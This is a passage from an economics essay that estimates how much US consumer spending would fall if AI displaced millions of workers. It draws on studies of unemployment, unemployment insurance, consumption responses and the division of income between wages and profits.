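McCrory was updating work that Anthropic published in March, which used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 percent whose jobs had no measured exposure. The method can detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. A quarter of the labor force is about 43 million people, so AI could have put 400,000 of them out of work without the method detecting it. At $80,000 each, that would be $32 billion a year in lost pay. But if the 5 million workers in the running example all came from that quarter, its unemployment rate would rise by more than 11 points, which the method would easily detect.

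McCrory and the Stanford economists disagree less than the headlines suggest. Neither finds widespread displacement. McCrory looks at unemployment among workers of all ages, while the 19 percent gap is in employment among one small age group. A graduate who can't find a first job may have no occupation listed in the survey, or may go back to school and not count as unemployed. Anthropic looked at hiring directly and found that workers aged 22 to 25 had become 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though that result was barely statistically significant.

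Other researchers disagree with McCrory about unemployment. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), Cleveland Fed economist Kaymak finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster. The results may differ partly because Kaymak measures an occupation's exposure by what AI can do, while McCrory measures it by what people use Claude for.

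In *Aggregate or Structural*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed found that job finding has fallen most since mid-2023 among workers with steady careers in exposed occupations. But they estimate that these workers account for at most about a third of the overall slowdown in leaving unemployment. Less exposed workers account for about half, so a general weakness in hiring must explain much of the slowdown. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

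The Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and its partner RAISE US give a larger number. They calculate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. At $80,000 each, 1.5 million jobs would pay $120 billion a year. That overestimates the income lost to AI, because many of the people who would have held those jobs have other ones, and because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also reduced hiring.

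So the 5 million layoffs in the example are hypothetical. The evidence through mid-2026 fits a slowdown in hiring, mostly of young people, with AI as one of several causes. It doesn't show how later AI systems will affect jobs. If displacement continues to happen through reduced hiring, unemployment insurance will replace very little of the lost income.

### What displaced workers earn later

The standard study of pay after a layoff is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with one employer, and compared those who left shrinking firms in the early 1980s with similar workers who kept their jobs. Several years later, the displaced workers still earned about 25 percent less a year than they would have otherwise. Losses were large even for those who found jobs at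 similar firms.

Steven Davis and Till von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) uses national Social Security records to estimate the earnings men lost over the 20 years after losing their jobs in mass layoffs. The men had worked for a larger employer for at least three years. With later years given less weight, their losses totaled 1.4 years of former pay if the national unemployment rate was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

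For someone who earned $80,000 a year, those losses are worth $112,000 and $224,000. Spread evenly over the 20 years at the 5 percent discount rate they used, the losses equal about 11 and 22 percent of former pay. The actual losses are much larger at first and shrink later.

Both studies cover long-serving workers, who lose more than recent hires because they give up seniority and skills that are worth most to their old employer. The findings may therefore overstate the losses of a 24-year-old customer service agent. They could understate those of an experienced programmer if AI shrinks the whole occupation, because the programmer would have less chance than a displaced steelworker of finding the same work at another employer.

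The dependence on the unemployment rate matters especially in the larger version of the example. According to McCrory, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people in June 2026. If that ratio still holds, there are roughly 7 million openings. They could absorb many of 5 million displaced workers if those workers had the right skills and lived in the right places, but they could not absorb 20 million.

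### Unemployment insurance and high earners

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance program, which pays a weekly benefit to people who lose a job through no fault of their own and have earned enough in the recent past. Most states aim to replace about half of former weekly pay, but only up to a cap. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026) lists caps from $235 a week in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington State. Here is what those rules pay a worker with steady earnings and no dependents, with the share of weekly pay in parentheses:

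| Annual pay | Weekly pay | Mississippi | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $769 | $235 (31%) | $385 (50%) | $385 (50%) |
| $80,000 | $1,538 | $235 (15%) | $450 (29%) | $770 (50%) |
| $160,000 | $3,077 | $235 (8%) | $450 (15%) | $1,152 (37%) |

Unemployment benefits are capped, so in California a worker who earned $160,000 a year gets the same $450 a week as one who earned $80,000. If AI displaces well-paid office workers, unemployment insurance will therefore replace a smaller share of their lost pay than it did for workers when factories closed.

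Benefits also run out. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida and Arkansas stop at 12. *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, from CBPP, a think tank that studies budgets and poverty, lists the same limit for North Carolina and Tennessee. A program that adds weeks when a state's unemployment is high was not active in any state when CBPP compiled its list. A worker who earned $80,000 a year and stays unemployed for a whole year can collect $20,020 in Washington, a quarter of former pay, but only $3,300, or 4 percent, in Florida, where the cap is $275 a week.

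Nationally, the average unemployment benefit was $480.62 a week in the year to March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. People collected for an average of 15.65 weeks, and 39.8 percent used up all the weeks they were entitled to.

Many unemployed people receive no unemployment benefits. In February 2026, 1.85 million people were on state benefits, equal to about 24 percent of the 7.57 million who were unemployed, according to NELP (2026), a group that advocates for workers. The share varies widely by state. *Benefit Adequacy and Recipiency Report* (Pavosevich, 2023) found that in 2022 it was below 15 percent in 12 states and above 30 percent in ten. The share can also fall when unemployment rises. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent during 2025, while the number of people collecting benefits fell by 12.8 percent.

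The 24 percent would be too low for the workers in the example, because the unemployed also include people who quit, people looking for a first job and people whose benefits have run out. Most workers laid off from a steady $80,000 job would qualify, but some would not apply and others would find work before their first payment. A reasonable middle estimate is that half of these laid-off workers would collect benefits.

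### Choosing the replacement share

A displaced worker in the example earned $60,000 a year after tax. The 25 percent tax rate is a round number for federal income, payroll and state income taxes combined, and is probably slightly high for a single person at this pay.

The replacement share then depends mostly on how long the worker is out of work. The table below covers the first year after a layoff. It assumes that new jobs pay 25 percent less than the old ones, as in the Pennsylvania study, and that half of the workers collect the average benefit for up to 26 weeks. It leaves out income tax on benefits.

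| Time out of work | Take-home pay from new job | Benefits, averaged over all workers | Share of $60,000 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $0 | $6,250 | 10% |
| 9 months | $11,250 | $6,250 | 29% |
| 4 months | $30,000 | $4,100 | 57% |

A replacement share of 10 percent therefore means that almost no displaced workers find work during the year, and 60 percent means that most are working again within about four months. The middle value, 30 percent, already corresponds to a weak job market. These shares apply to the whole economy only if the new jobs are additional. If displaced workers take jobs that other applicants would have gotten, the national share is lower.

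Applied to the example, the three shares give the following losses.

| | 5 million workers | 20 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay per year | $400 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Less 25% tax | −$100 billion | −$400 billion |
| Take-home pay lost | $300 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Loss of disposable income, low case (60% replaced) | $120 billion | $480 billion |
| Loss of disposable income, middle case (30% replaced) | $210 billion | $840 billion |
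| Loss of disposable income, high case (10% replaced) | $270 billion | $1.08 trillion |

Governments, rather than households, lose the $100 billion in tax. Whether they would cut their own spending in response is a separate question. They would also have to pay for benefits. In the middle case, paying 2.5 million people $12,500 each would cost $31 billion, nearly as much as the $34.4 billion that the regular program paid to all recipients in 2024.

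Total US disposable income is about $24 trillion a year, so the middle case for 5 million workers is a loss of 0.9 percent of that income. Most of the range from $120 billion to $270 billion reflects uncertainty about how quickly people find work.

Multiplying the income loss in the smaller example by four probably understates the loss in the larger one. With 20 million people out of work and too few openings for them, a replacement share near 10 percent is more plausible than 30 percent, unless Congress extends benefits. At 10 percent, a fourfold increase in lost jobs raises lost income about fivefold, from $210 billion to $1.08 trillion.

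The replacement share also changes after the first year. If all 5 million workers have new jobs that pay 25 percent less, they lose $75 billion of take-home pay in the second year. If none has found work, they lose the full $300 billion because regular benefits have run out.

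## Estimating how much displaced workers cut their spending

In the middle case for 5 million workers, each one loses an average of $42,000 of disposable income in the first year. How much of that loss turns into lower spending depends on their marginal propensity to consume (MPC):

cut in spending = lost disposable income × MPC

The $210 billion income loss is already net of taxes, benefits and pay from new jobs, so the MPC has to come from studies that measure income losses the same way. Someone who loses $1,800 of monthly pay, receives $600 in benefits and spends $550 less has cut spending by 46 cents per dollar of lost income, but only 31 cents per dollar of lost pay. Applying the 31 cents to the $210 billion would count the benefits twice.

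### What two theories predict

The simplest version of Keynes's theory is a straight line, known as the consumption function:

consumer spending = a + b × disposable income

Here *a* is what households would spend with no income, and *b* is the MPC. Spending depends only on current income, so a household cuts its spending by the same amount in the first year of an income loss whether the loss lasts one year or many.

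Kuznets's historical figures gave one reason to doubt the straight line. They showed households spending a steady share of their income over many decades, although Keynes had expected the share to fall as people grew richer. In *A Theory of the Consumption Function* (1957), the American economist Milton Friedman argued instead that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run, which he called permanent income. Under this permanent income hypothesis, households save in good years and draw on those savings in bad ones, so a temporary loss of income hardly changes their spending. A permanent loss reduces spending almost one for one, because households don't expect their income to recover.

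The two theories give very different answers for a worker who loses $42,000.

| | Loss lasts one year | Loss recurs every year |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes, with an MPC of 0.6 | Spends $25,200 less that year | Spends $25,200 less each year |
| Friedman | Spends about $1,050 less each year | Spends about $42,000 less each year |

The $1,050 assumes that the worker lives another 40 years and earns no interest on savings.

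Most displaced workers suffer both kinds of loss, going some months without pay and then taking a job that pays less for years. When they are laid off, they don't know how large either loss will be. If Friedman is right, a bookkeeper who thinks software has permanently replaced bookkeepers should cut spending much more than one who expects to find a similar job within a few months, even if both lost the same paycheck.

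### Savings, credit and fixed bills

People who lose their jobs need cash or credit to keep up their spending through a bad year, and many have neither. *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) estimates that the typical American on unemployment benefits in the mid-2010s had about $4,100 in cash and other assets that are easy to sell. That is less than the $5,000 the $80,000 worker in the example takes home each month. Households built up extra cash during the pandemic, but Fortune (2025) reported that Chase customers could no longer rely on it by late 2025.

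Unemployed workers borrow little on credit cards to keep up their spending. Balances on Chase cards rose by only about $20 a month while people collected benefits, enough to pay for less than 0.5 percent of their spending. This may be partly because lenders consider people without a paycheck a poor credit risk.

When income falls, households that keep up their fixed payments have to cut the rest of their budget more sharply. Suppose a household takes home $5,000 a month and owes $2,000 of that for its mortgage, car loan and insurance. If its income falls by $1,500 and it keeps up those payments without drawing on savings, it has to cut the other $3,000 of its budget in half. If it stops paying the mortgage, it can use that money to keep shopping for a while. This supports measured consumer spending, because the national accounts don't count mortgage payments as part of it.

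After a job loss, a household's cash seems to affect its spending more than the state of the economy does. JPMorgan Chase examined over 2 million US job losses since 2007 and found that household characteristics such as cash balances explained far more of the variation in spending cuts than the business cycle or local job markets did. So the larger version of the example should use a higher MPC if people stay out of work long enough to use up their savings, but not just because unemployment is high.

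### What happens when benefits run out

Ganong and Noel followed about 182,000 households that received unemployment benefits by direct deposit into Chase accounts in 20 states between January 2014 and June 2016. They measured monthly spending from card payments, cash withdrawals and electronic transfers, and compared it with that of similar households during months of employment. Their main results cover nondurable goods and services, such as groceries, fuel, restaurant meals and haircuts, in the 17 states that paid benefits for six months.

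Spending fell by 6 percent at the start of unemployment, then by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ran out, it fell by another 12 percent in a single month, more than in all the earlier months together. Households spent 16 percent less at grocery stores and 15 percent less at drugstores, while their payments on utilities, insurance and debts fell much less. Spending stayed low for at least five more months.

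In Florida, where benefits lasted four months at the time, spending fell sharply after four months instead of six, which suggests that the end of benefits caused the drop.

This last drop is a problem for the permanent income hypothesis because everyone on benefits could know when they would end. A household that planned ahead would have cut its spending a little each month and saved some of the benefit money. Limits on borrowing explain why people without savings can't spend more before a tax refund arrives, but not why people fail to save before a loss they can see coming, since saving doesn't require credit. In Ganong and Noel's model, even a forward-looking person with no savings and no credit cuts back gradually.

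A mix of patient and impatient households explains the fall in spending when benefits end better than growing pessimism about finding work does. In the best-fitting version of the model, about a quarter of households care much more about the current month than about later ones and spend roughly what comes in, while the rest plan ahead. The impatient households make up a third of those still unemployed by the fifth month, because they also put off looking for work. Pessimism may still increase in the last month of benefits, since many people find work then and others see that they haven't. The monthly chance of finding a job did rise, from 19 to 26 percent, but the model would need a rise more than twice that size to explain the fall in spending.

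Ganong and Noel estimated the MPC by comparing states with higher and lower benefits. Each extra dollar of benefits raised nondurable spending by 27 cents within a month. An MPC of 0.27 is too low for the example because the nondurable category covers only 44 percent of the money that left these accounts. Two rough estimates for all spending are much higher. Total outflows rose by 83 cents per dollar of benefits, but this is an upper limit because some of that money went into savings accounts. Food spending rose by 10 cents, which implies that total spending rose by 77 cents if food stays at 13 percent of a household's budget.

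Earlier surveys had found a similar fall in food spending. In 1997, the economist Jonathan Gruber estimated it at 6.8 percent, and the closest comparison in the bank data is 6.2 percent. The drop when benefits end is the newer finding, since researchers can't detect it with surveys that reach people once a year.

### Lower estimates from Europe

In *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, Andersen, Jensen and colleagues linked customer records from Denmark's largest bank to government registers, so they could see how else households made up for lost pay besides cutting spending. Over the two years after a job loss, households made up 30 percent of the lost income by spending less and 50 percent by saving less in liquid assets. American households in Ganong and Noel's study had much less to fall back on. Those who used up their unemployment benefits had drawn down their savings by only $1,389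 on average by then.

In *The consumption response to unemployment*, Bonnet, Le Grand and colleagues (2024) followed customers of the French bank La Banque Postale who lost their jobs and collected benefits. One month after the job loss, the drop in spending equaled 5 percent of the lost income. By the sixth month it equaled 46 percent, and over the whole six months it equaled 36 percent. The six-month figure ranged from 19 percent for the quarter of households with the most liquid assets to 56 percent for the quarter with the least. Income made less difference than liquid assets did. These figures may be somewhat low, because the study leaves out rent paid by transfer, which the bank's data don't distinguish from money moved between accounts.

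The newest study of this kind is *Unemployment, benefits and household spending* (2026), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute. It covers 10,760 people who lost jobs between 2018 and 2023, excluding the main pandemic period, and then claimed benefits. They had been taking home about £1,800 a month. Their benefits rose by £600 a month, so their income fell by £1,200. They cut their spending by £550, or 46p for each pound of lost income. Their spending recovered quickly when they found work.

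The 0.46 is uncertain because it depends on how some payments and transfers are classified. After the first month, these people weren't running down the bank accounts that IFS could see. The £650 gap between lost income and lower spending came from about £400 a month in unexplained payments into their accounts and about £250 less in transfers out. If the payments were gifts or savings from other accounts, and the transfers had been going into savings, 0.46 is right. But the payments could be wages from casual work, and the transfers could be rent. In that case, income and spending both fell by £800, and the ratio is 1. The true ratio is probably between the two, but there is also an error in the other direction, because the measure of spending includes some transfers that IFS couldn't identify.

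IFS also split the sample into thirds by the share of income they lost. The third who lost about 90 percent of their income cut spending by 26 percent, while the third who lost about 30 percent cut it by 6 percent. The groups also differ in earnings and family size, so benefits may not explain all of the difference in spending cuts.

These bank account studies all cover people who received unemployment benefits. Many of the displaced workers in the example would not get them, and a graduate who never gets hired usually has no benefits and little savings. This is a reason to expect a higher MPC in the United States than the European averages.

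### Temporary and lasting losses in the same data

Studies of unemployment can't easily separate a temporary loss from a lasting one. Carlsson, D'Amico and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the MPC-Liquidity Gradient in High-Quality Data*, tried to do so with Swedish tax records from 2000 to 2007. They used each person's income in earlier and later years to estimate how much of any change lasted, and worked out spending from income and changes in wealth. Their equation, in simplified form, is:

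% change in spending ≈ λ × lasting % change in income + γ × temporary % change in income

For temporary changes, the estimated annual MPC averages about 0.5, ranging from 0.7 for the tenth of people with the least cash relative to their income to 0.3 for the tenth with the most. For lasting changes, λ is close to 1 regardless of how much cash people have. So Friedman's theory predicts the response to lasting losses well, but it badly underestimates the response to temporary ones, for which it predicts an MPC close to zero.

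A λ of 1 means that a 10 percent fall in lasting income lowers spending by 10 percent. Multiplying λ by the share of income that people spend gives the MPC, the cents of spending lost per dollar of lost income. US consumer spending equals about 93 percent of disposable income, so the Swedish result would imply an MPC of roughly 0.9 for a lasting loss. Most of the income changes in the Swedish data were not layoffs, and the main sample consists of single people, who have no partner's pay to rely on.

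### Why high earners may cut later and by more

Well-paid workers tend to have more savings, and some receive severance pay, which can hide a loss for months. In Brazil, where laid-off workers often receive a lump sum, Gerard and Naritomi found in *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing* that workers raised their spending by 35 percent at the time of the layoff, despite a long-term loss of 14 percent. Card payments in the month of a mass layoff could therefore make it look harmless.

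The eventual cut can still be large in dollars. Take two workers in California, where benefits stop at $450 a week:

| | $40,000 worker | $160,000 worker |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly take-home pay, assuming 20% and 30% tax | $2,667 | $9,333 |
| Monthly benefits | $1,668 | $1,950 |
| Monthly income loss | about $1,000 | about $7,400 |
| Cut in spending | $900 (MPC of 0.9) | $2,220 (MPC of 0.3) |

The better-paid worker covers most of the lost pay from savings but still cuts monthly spending by more than twice as many dollars as the lower-paid worker, and the cut grows if the savings run out. A high salary doesn't guarantee savings. In the French data, liquid assets predicted the spending response better than income did, so a lawyer with a large mortgage and an empty bank account may cut back as fast as a cashier.

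Recent US data offer only indirect evidence about timing. Bank of America Institute (2026) found that spending by the top 5 percent of earners was growing faster than their after-tax wages in the summer of 2026, probably because of rising share prices. Wealth can thus keep spending up when wage growth slows, but most of these households hadn't lost a job.

### Workers who keep their jobs

Layoffs can also reduce spending by people who are still employed. Workers who fear they will be next may save more, which economists call precautionary saving. If each of the roughly 165 million employed Americans saved an extra $1,000 a year, spending would fall by about $165 billion. If only one in ten did, it would fall by about $16.5 billion.

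Some workers do seem to cut back before they lose their jobs. *Consumption effects of job loss expectations* (2023) uses a euro-area survey that asks workers how likely they are to lose their jobs. Workers who lost a job unexpectedly cut their spending, but those who had expected the loss cut theirs less. One explanation is that they had already cut back. If so, workers who fear losing their jobs to AI would make some of their cuts in the months before the layoffs, and studies that measure spending only from the layoff onward would miss those cuts.

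American evidence on fear of AI points the other way. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* uses a national survey of about 1,300 household heads, taken in December 2024 and December 2025. In the 2025 wave, about 10 percent of respondents feared losing their own job to AI. After adjustment for income, age and other differences, worried workers were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year.

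That doesn't rule out precautionary saving. People who expect to lose their pay soon may also expect to have less to save. Some were already struggling with high prices, and that struggle was even more strongly linked to lower expected saving. The survey also counted planned investments separately from saving, and it recorded plans, not behavior.

Weak hiring may make people cautious about spending even when layoffs are low. PYMNTS's *New Data* (2026) reports that American workers are more confident of keeping their jobs than of finding new ones, and that they are delaying major purchases. Axios' *It's a feel-bad job market for high-earning professionals* (2026) describes similar anxiety among well-paid office workers after layoffs at companies such as Amazon. Neither shows how much this caution has reduced spending.

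Over a longer period, extra saving doesn't necessarily reduce demand. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that save against the risk of falling into lower-paid work. Prices adjust freely in the model and savings finance new capital, so automation can raise or lower consumption depending on the assumptions. In the first year or two, fear could reduce spending by anywhere from nothing to tens of billions of dollars. The example assumes no such reduction, which probably makes the high case a little too low.

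### The cut in spending in the example

Applying an MPC of 0.4 and one of 0.9 to the middle estimate of lost income gives the following range.

| | 5 million workers | 20 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of disposable income, middle case | $210 billion | $840 billion |
| Cut in spending, low case (MPC of 0.4) | $84 billion | $336 billion |
| Cut in spending, high case (MPC of 0.9) | $189 billion | $756 billion |
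| Cut as a share of consumer spending | 0.4% to 0.8% | 1.5% to 3.4% |

The Danish, French and British results support the low end, which suits workers who have savings, receive benefits and expect to find similar work within months. The Swedish result for lasting losses supports the high end, and the rough US figures of 0.77 and 0.83 are close to it. For the first year of a wave of US layoffs, an MPC between 0.5 and 0.8 seems more likely than either extreme.

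The MPC and the income loss also tend to rise together, because people who stay out of work longer lose more income and use up more of their savings. If 20 million workers lose their jobs and only 10 percent of their income is replaced, an MPC of 0.9 means they cut their spending by $972 billion.

Applying an MPC from a study of one-time payments, such as tax rebates, to a permanent loss of pay is a common error. In Bonnet and colleagues' data, the same households spent only about 20 cents of each extra euro in their final settlement from an employer, but by the sixth month of unemployment they were cutting their spending by 46 cents for each euro of lost income.

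The error grows with time. If all 5 million workers are in lower-paid jobs by the second year, together they are still losing $75 billion of take-home pay a year. With an MPC of 0.2, they would cut their spending by $15 billion a year. If they have accepted that their old salaries aren't coming back, 0.9 is a better guess, and the cut is $67.5 billion a year.

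## Following the money that employers save

In the first year, the 5 million displaced workers cut their spending by $84 billion to $189 billion, while their former employers save $400 billion. Demand holds up if the people and firms who end up with that money spend an extra 21 to 47 cents of each dollar. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives a similar break-even condition for business owners.

The example assumes that employers pay $100 billion to AI suppliers, cut their prices by $100 billion and keep $200 billion as profit. About a tenth of what the workers stop buying was imported, so their spending on US output falls somewhat less than their total spending, by about $75 billion to $170 billion.

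### Say, Ricardo and Malthus on machines

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in his *Treatise on Political Economy* (1803) that people pay for products with other products, so anyone who produces something to sell gains the means to buy something else. This view, now called Say's law, implies that one trade can have too few customers, but that all trades together can't for long. His followers applied the idea to machinery. They argued that however a manufacturer uses the wages saved by installing a machine, the money employs someone. It pays the machine's maker, who hires workers, or it lets customers pay lower prices and buy other things, or the manufacturer keeps it as profit to spend or invest. These are the three uses of the money in the running example. Karl Marx, who rejected this reasoning, called it the theory of compensation.

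The English economist David Ricardo accepted the argument until 1821, when he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to explain why he had changed his mind. His example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on workers. They produce £15,000 of food and other necessities, which leaves a £2,000 profit. One year he has half of the workers build a machine instead, so the year's output is a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to employ workers the next year. His profit is unchanged, but he can pay for £7,500 less labor.

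In Ricardo's account, workers lose their jobs because employers have spent money once available for wages on a machine, not because of a lack of customers. He still accepted Say's law. He expected cheaper goods to help owners save and hire more over time, and he opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then move abroad.

His friend Thomas Malthus did worry about having too few customers. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), Malthus argued that if the rich saved too much and invested the savings in more productive capacity, they would make more goods than people would buy at a profitable price. Ricardo answered that savers invest, and that their investment provides wages that workers spend. Keynes later took Malthus's side. He pointed out that someone who decides not to have dinner today has not ordered a dinner for next week, so the restaurant loses a sale and has no future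 order to prepare for.

Two centuries of mechanization have not caused lasting mass unemployment, which supports Say's law over the long run. The law is a poor guide over a year or two, because sales fall in many industries at once in every recession.

### What AI suppliers do with their revenue

Suppose AI suppliers and their American contractors, including power companies, pay $30 billion of the $100 billion to their workers, spend $40 billion on chips and servers, and keep $30 billion as profit. The electricity bill does not itself add to GDP, because the price of what the employer sells already includes it. Demand rises when people spend what they earn from the AI business, or when the suppliers buy new American-made buildings and equipment.

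After taxes, saving and imports, the workers would spend roughly $15 billion to $20 billion of their $30 billion on US output. The $40 billion for chips and servers adds much less to US demand if the machines come from Taiwan. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, attributes 0.7 percentage points of US growth in 2025 to digital investment. But the economist Menzie Chinn found that imports of computing equipment and semiconductors could nearly cancel out the effect of computer and software investment on GDP, according to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026). Adding data center construction through 2025 did not change his conclusion.

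Suppliers have been building data centers for customers they expect to have later, so some of the demand from construction may come years before the layoffs. Suppliers could be building less by the time employers replace 5 million workers. Investors could also become less willing to fund construction before then. Chinn notes in Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026) that falling technology share prices make it more expensive for AI firms to raise money.

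The location of AI companies matters even more for other countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) models a country, such as Britain, that rents its AI from foreign owners and sends them about an eighth of its output in license fees. The United States receives such fees, so when a British insurer replaces its staff with an American AI system, part of the saved pay becomes American income. The example leaves out this income, so its offsets are a little too small.

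For the $100 billion, the example uses an offset of $15 billion if only the AI workers' spending adds to demand, $30 billion if suppliers also do some extra building, and $60 billion if they buy $40 billion of American construction, power equipment and software.

### Lower prices

An accounting firm that automates bookkeeping may cut its fees to win clients from rivals. A client who used to pay $1,000 and now pays $900 has $100 to spend elsewhere. Total spending in dollars falls if the client saves any of that $100. But the client still gets the same accounting work, so anything the client buys with the $100 is extra output. The example therefore measures demand at the old prices.

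Citadel Securities, a trading firm, relied partly on this effect in its reply to the Citrini scenario. Of the three uses of the money, price cuts probably raise consumer spending the most per dollar, because they reach ordinary households rather than mainly shareholders. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve note (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025), estimates that Americans spend about 65 cents of each extra dollar of income other than government benefits. If customers treat the lower prices as a lasting gain, the Swedish results suggest they will eventually spend about 90 cents.

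How much of the savings customers get depends on competition. A firm with few rivals can automate without cutting its prices. When the customers are other businesses, a price cut first adds to their profit, and consumers benefit only if those businesses then cut their own prices. Displaced workers lose their pay at once, while price cuts take time to reach consumers.

If a tenth of the spending goes to imports, the $100 billion in price cuts adds about $45 billion to US demand with an MPC of 0.5, about $60 billion with an MPC of 0.65, and about $80 billion with an MPC of 0.9.

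### Taxes, dividends and buybacks

Federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of taxable profit, so the Treasury would collect about $42 billion of the $200 billion. It would collect less at first if firms bought new equipment, because they can deduct the full cost right away. The lost pay had brought in about $100 billion in taxes. Wossnig notes that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that governments tax the profit from automating the job much more lightly. If governments don't change their spending in the first round, the $42 billion reduces their borrowing but adds nothing to demand.

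Companies can pay the remaining $158 billion to shareholders or keep it. A dividend pays shareholders in cash. In a buyback, the company pays cash for some of its own shares. The sale itself doesn't make the sellers richer, although they may already be richer because higher profits have raised the share price.

*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) cites evidence that Swedish households spend significantly less out of capital gains than out of dividends. So $1 billion of profit could add more to consumption if companies paid it out as dividends than if they used it for buybacks, even if shareholders gained the same amount before tax.

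Most of the money goes to people who were already rich. In the third quarter of 2025, the wealthiest tenth of households owned 87.4 percent of household-held corporate stock and mutual fund shares, and the poorest half owned 1.1 percent, according to Fed data that Bayraktar uses. In many standard models, very wealthy people eventually spend more than their income, but in reality they keep saving. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) explains this by assuming that people value wealth for its own sake. Its model produces saving rates of 18, 28 and 53 percent at three points in the wealth distribution.

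### When saved profit becomes investment

A company that spends its retained profit on a new warehouse pays for output directly. If it puts the money in a bank or pays off debt instead, someone else has to borrow and build for that money to pay for output. When owners save more, lenders have more to lend, so interest rates fall, and a warehouse that wasn't worth building at 7 percent may be worth building at 5 percent.

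More saving may not lead to more investment. A firm that expects fewer customers won't build a warehouse even with cheap credit. Interest rates may already be close to zero, with little room to fall. And savers may just buy existing shares, land and houses.

In two models of AI investment, the outcome depends heavily on what investors expect. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, AI moves income to owners who save a lot, which over time lowers interest rates and can sustain an economy with far more capital and higher wages. The economy gets there only if investors overvalue companies for a time, so that high share prices finance a building boom. It stays at the higher level if share prices fall after the data centers are built, but returns to where it started if they fall too early.

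Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a technology that raises the return on every kind of capital, especially AI capital. Investment then shifts toward AI and away from other buildings and machines. Part of a data center boom may therefore replace other investment, in which case total investment rises by less than the cost of the data centers.

In late 2026, interest rates are well above zero and AI companies want more capital, so saved profit is more likely to become investment than it was in the weak recovery after 2008. If AI investment fell, this would become less likely just as employers' savings were growing.

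### Wage-led and profit-led demand

The Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1955 that a country's saving depends on how income divides between wages and profits, because people save a larger share of profits than of wages. His colleague Luigi Pasinetti added in 1962 that workers who save come to own capital and so receive profits too (Edhan and Hellman, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, 2026). Many models of automation still use Kaldor's division. Wossnig assumes households spend 85 cents of each dollar of labor income and 35 cents of each dollar of capital income, so moving a dollar from wages to profits lowers consumption by 50 cents. Imas assumes 90 and 20 cents in a numerical example, which makes the drop 70 cents.

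These are assumptions, and consumption is only part of demand. Economists call an economy wage-led if shifting income from profits to wages raises total demand, and profit-led if the shift lowers demand. In *Unemployment and the Real Wage* (1990), Amit Bhaduri and Stephen Marglin showed that either is possible. When a dollar moves from wages to profits, consumption falls, but investment may rise because production is more profitable, and exports may rise because labor costs less.

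Özlem Onaran and Giorgos Galanis estimated each of these effects for the United States in *Is aggregate demand wage-led or profit-led?* (2012), using data from 1960 to 2007. For each dollar that moved from wages to profits, consumption fell by about 43 cents. Investment did not change measurably and net exports rose slightly, so total private demand fell by about 39 cents, which makes the US economy wage-led. At this rate, the $200 billion that becomes profit in the example would lower demand by about $78 billion, before counting any effect of the AI payments or price cuts.

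Nelson Barbosa-Filho and Lance Taylor came to the opposite conclusion in *Distributive and Demand Cycles in the US Economy* (2006). They studied how the wage share and output move over the business cycle, and found that a higher wage share tends to lower output. The business cycle may explain some of this result. Early in a recovery, firms sell more before they hire more, so profits rise first and strong growth follows, even if the profits didn't cause it. Robert Blecker (2016) suggested in *Wage-led versus profit-led demand regimes* that both results could hold, because investment responds to profits quickly while consumption adjusts to lost wages over years.

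None of these studies isolates automation. Firms may have no new reason to invest if profits rise because wages stagnate, but they have a reason to buy AI systems if profits rise because AI can do more. Investment might therefore respond more than Onaran and Galanis found. Based on the import figures, US producers would probably get only part of the spending on AI systems.

### What shareholders spend when stocks rise

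It is hard to measure how much rising share prices increase spending, because share prices also rise when investors expect a stronger economy. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing US counties. When the national stock market rises, people in counties where residents own a lot of stock gain more than people in counties where residents own little. If they spend the gains, local restaurants and shops should hire more people, but local factories that sell to the whole country should not.

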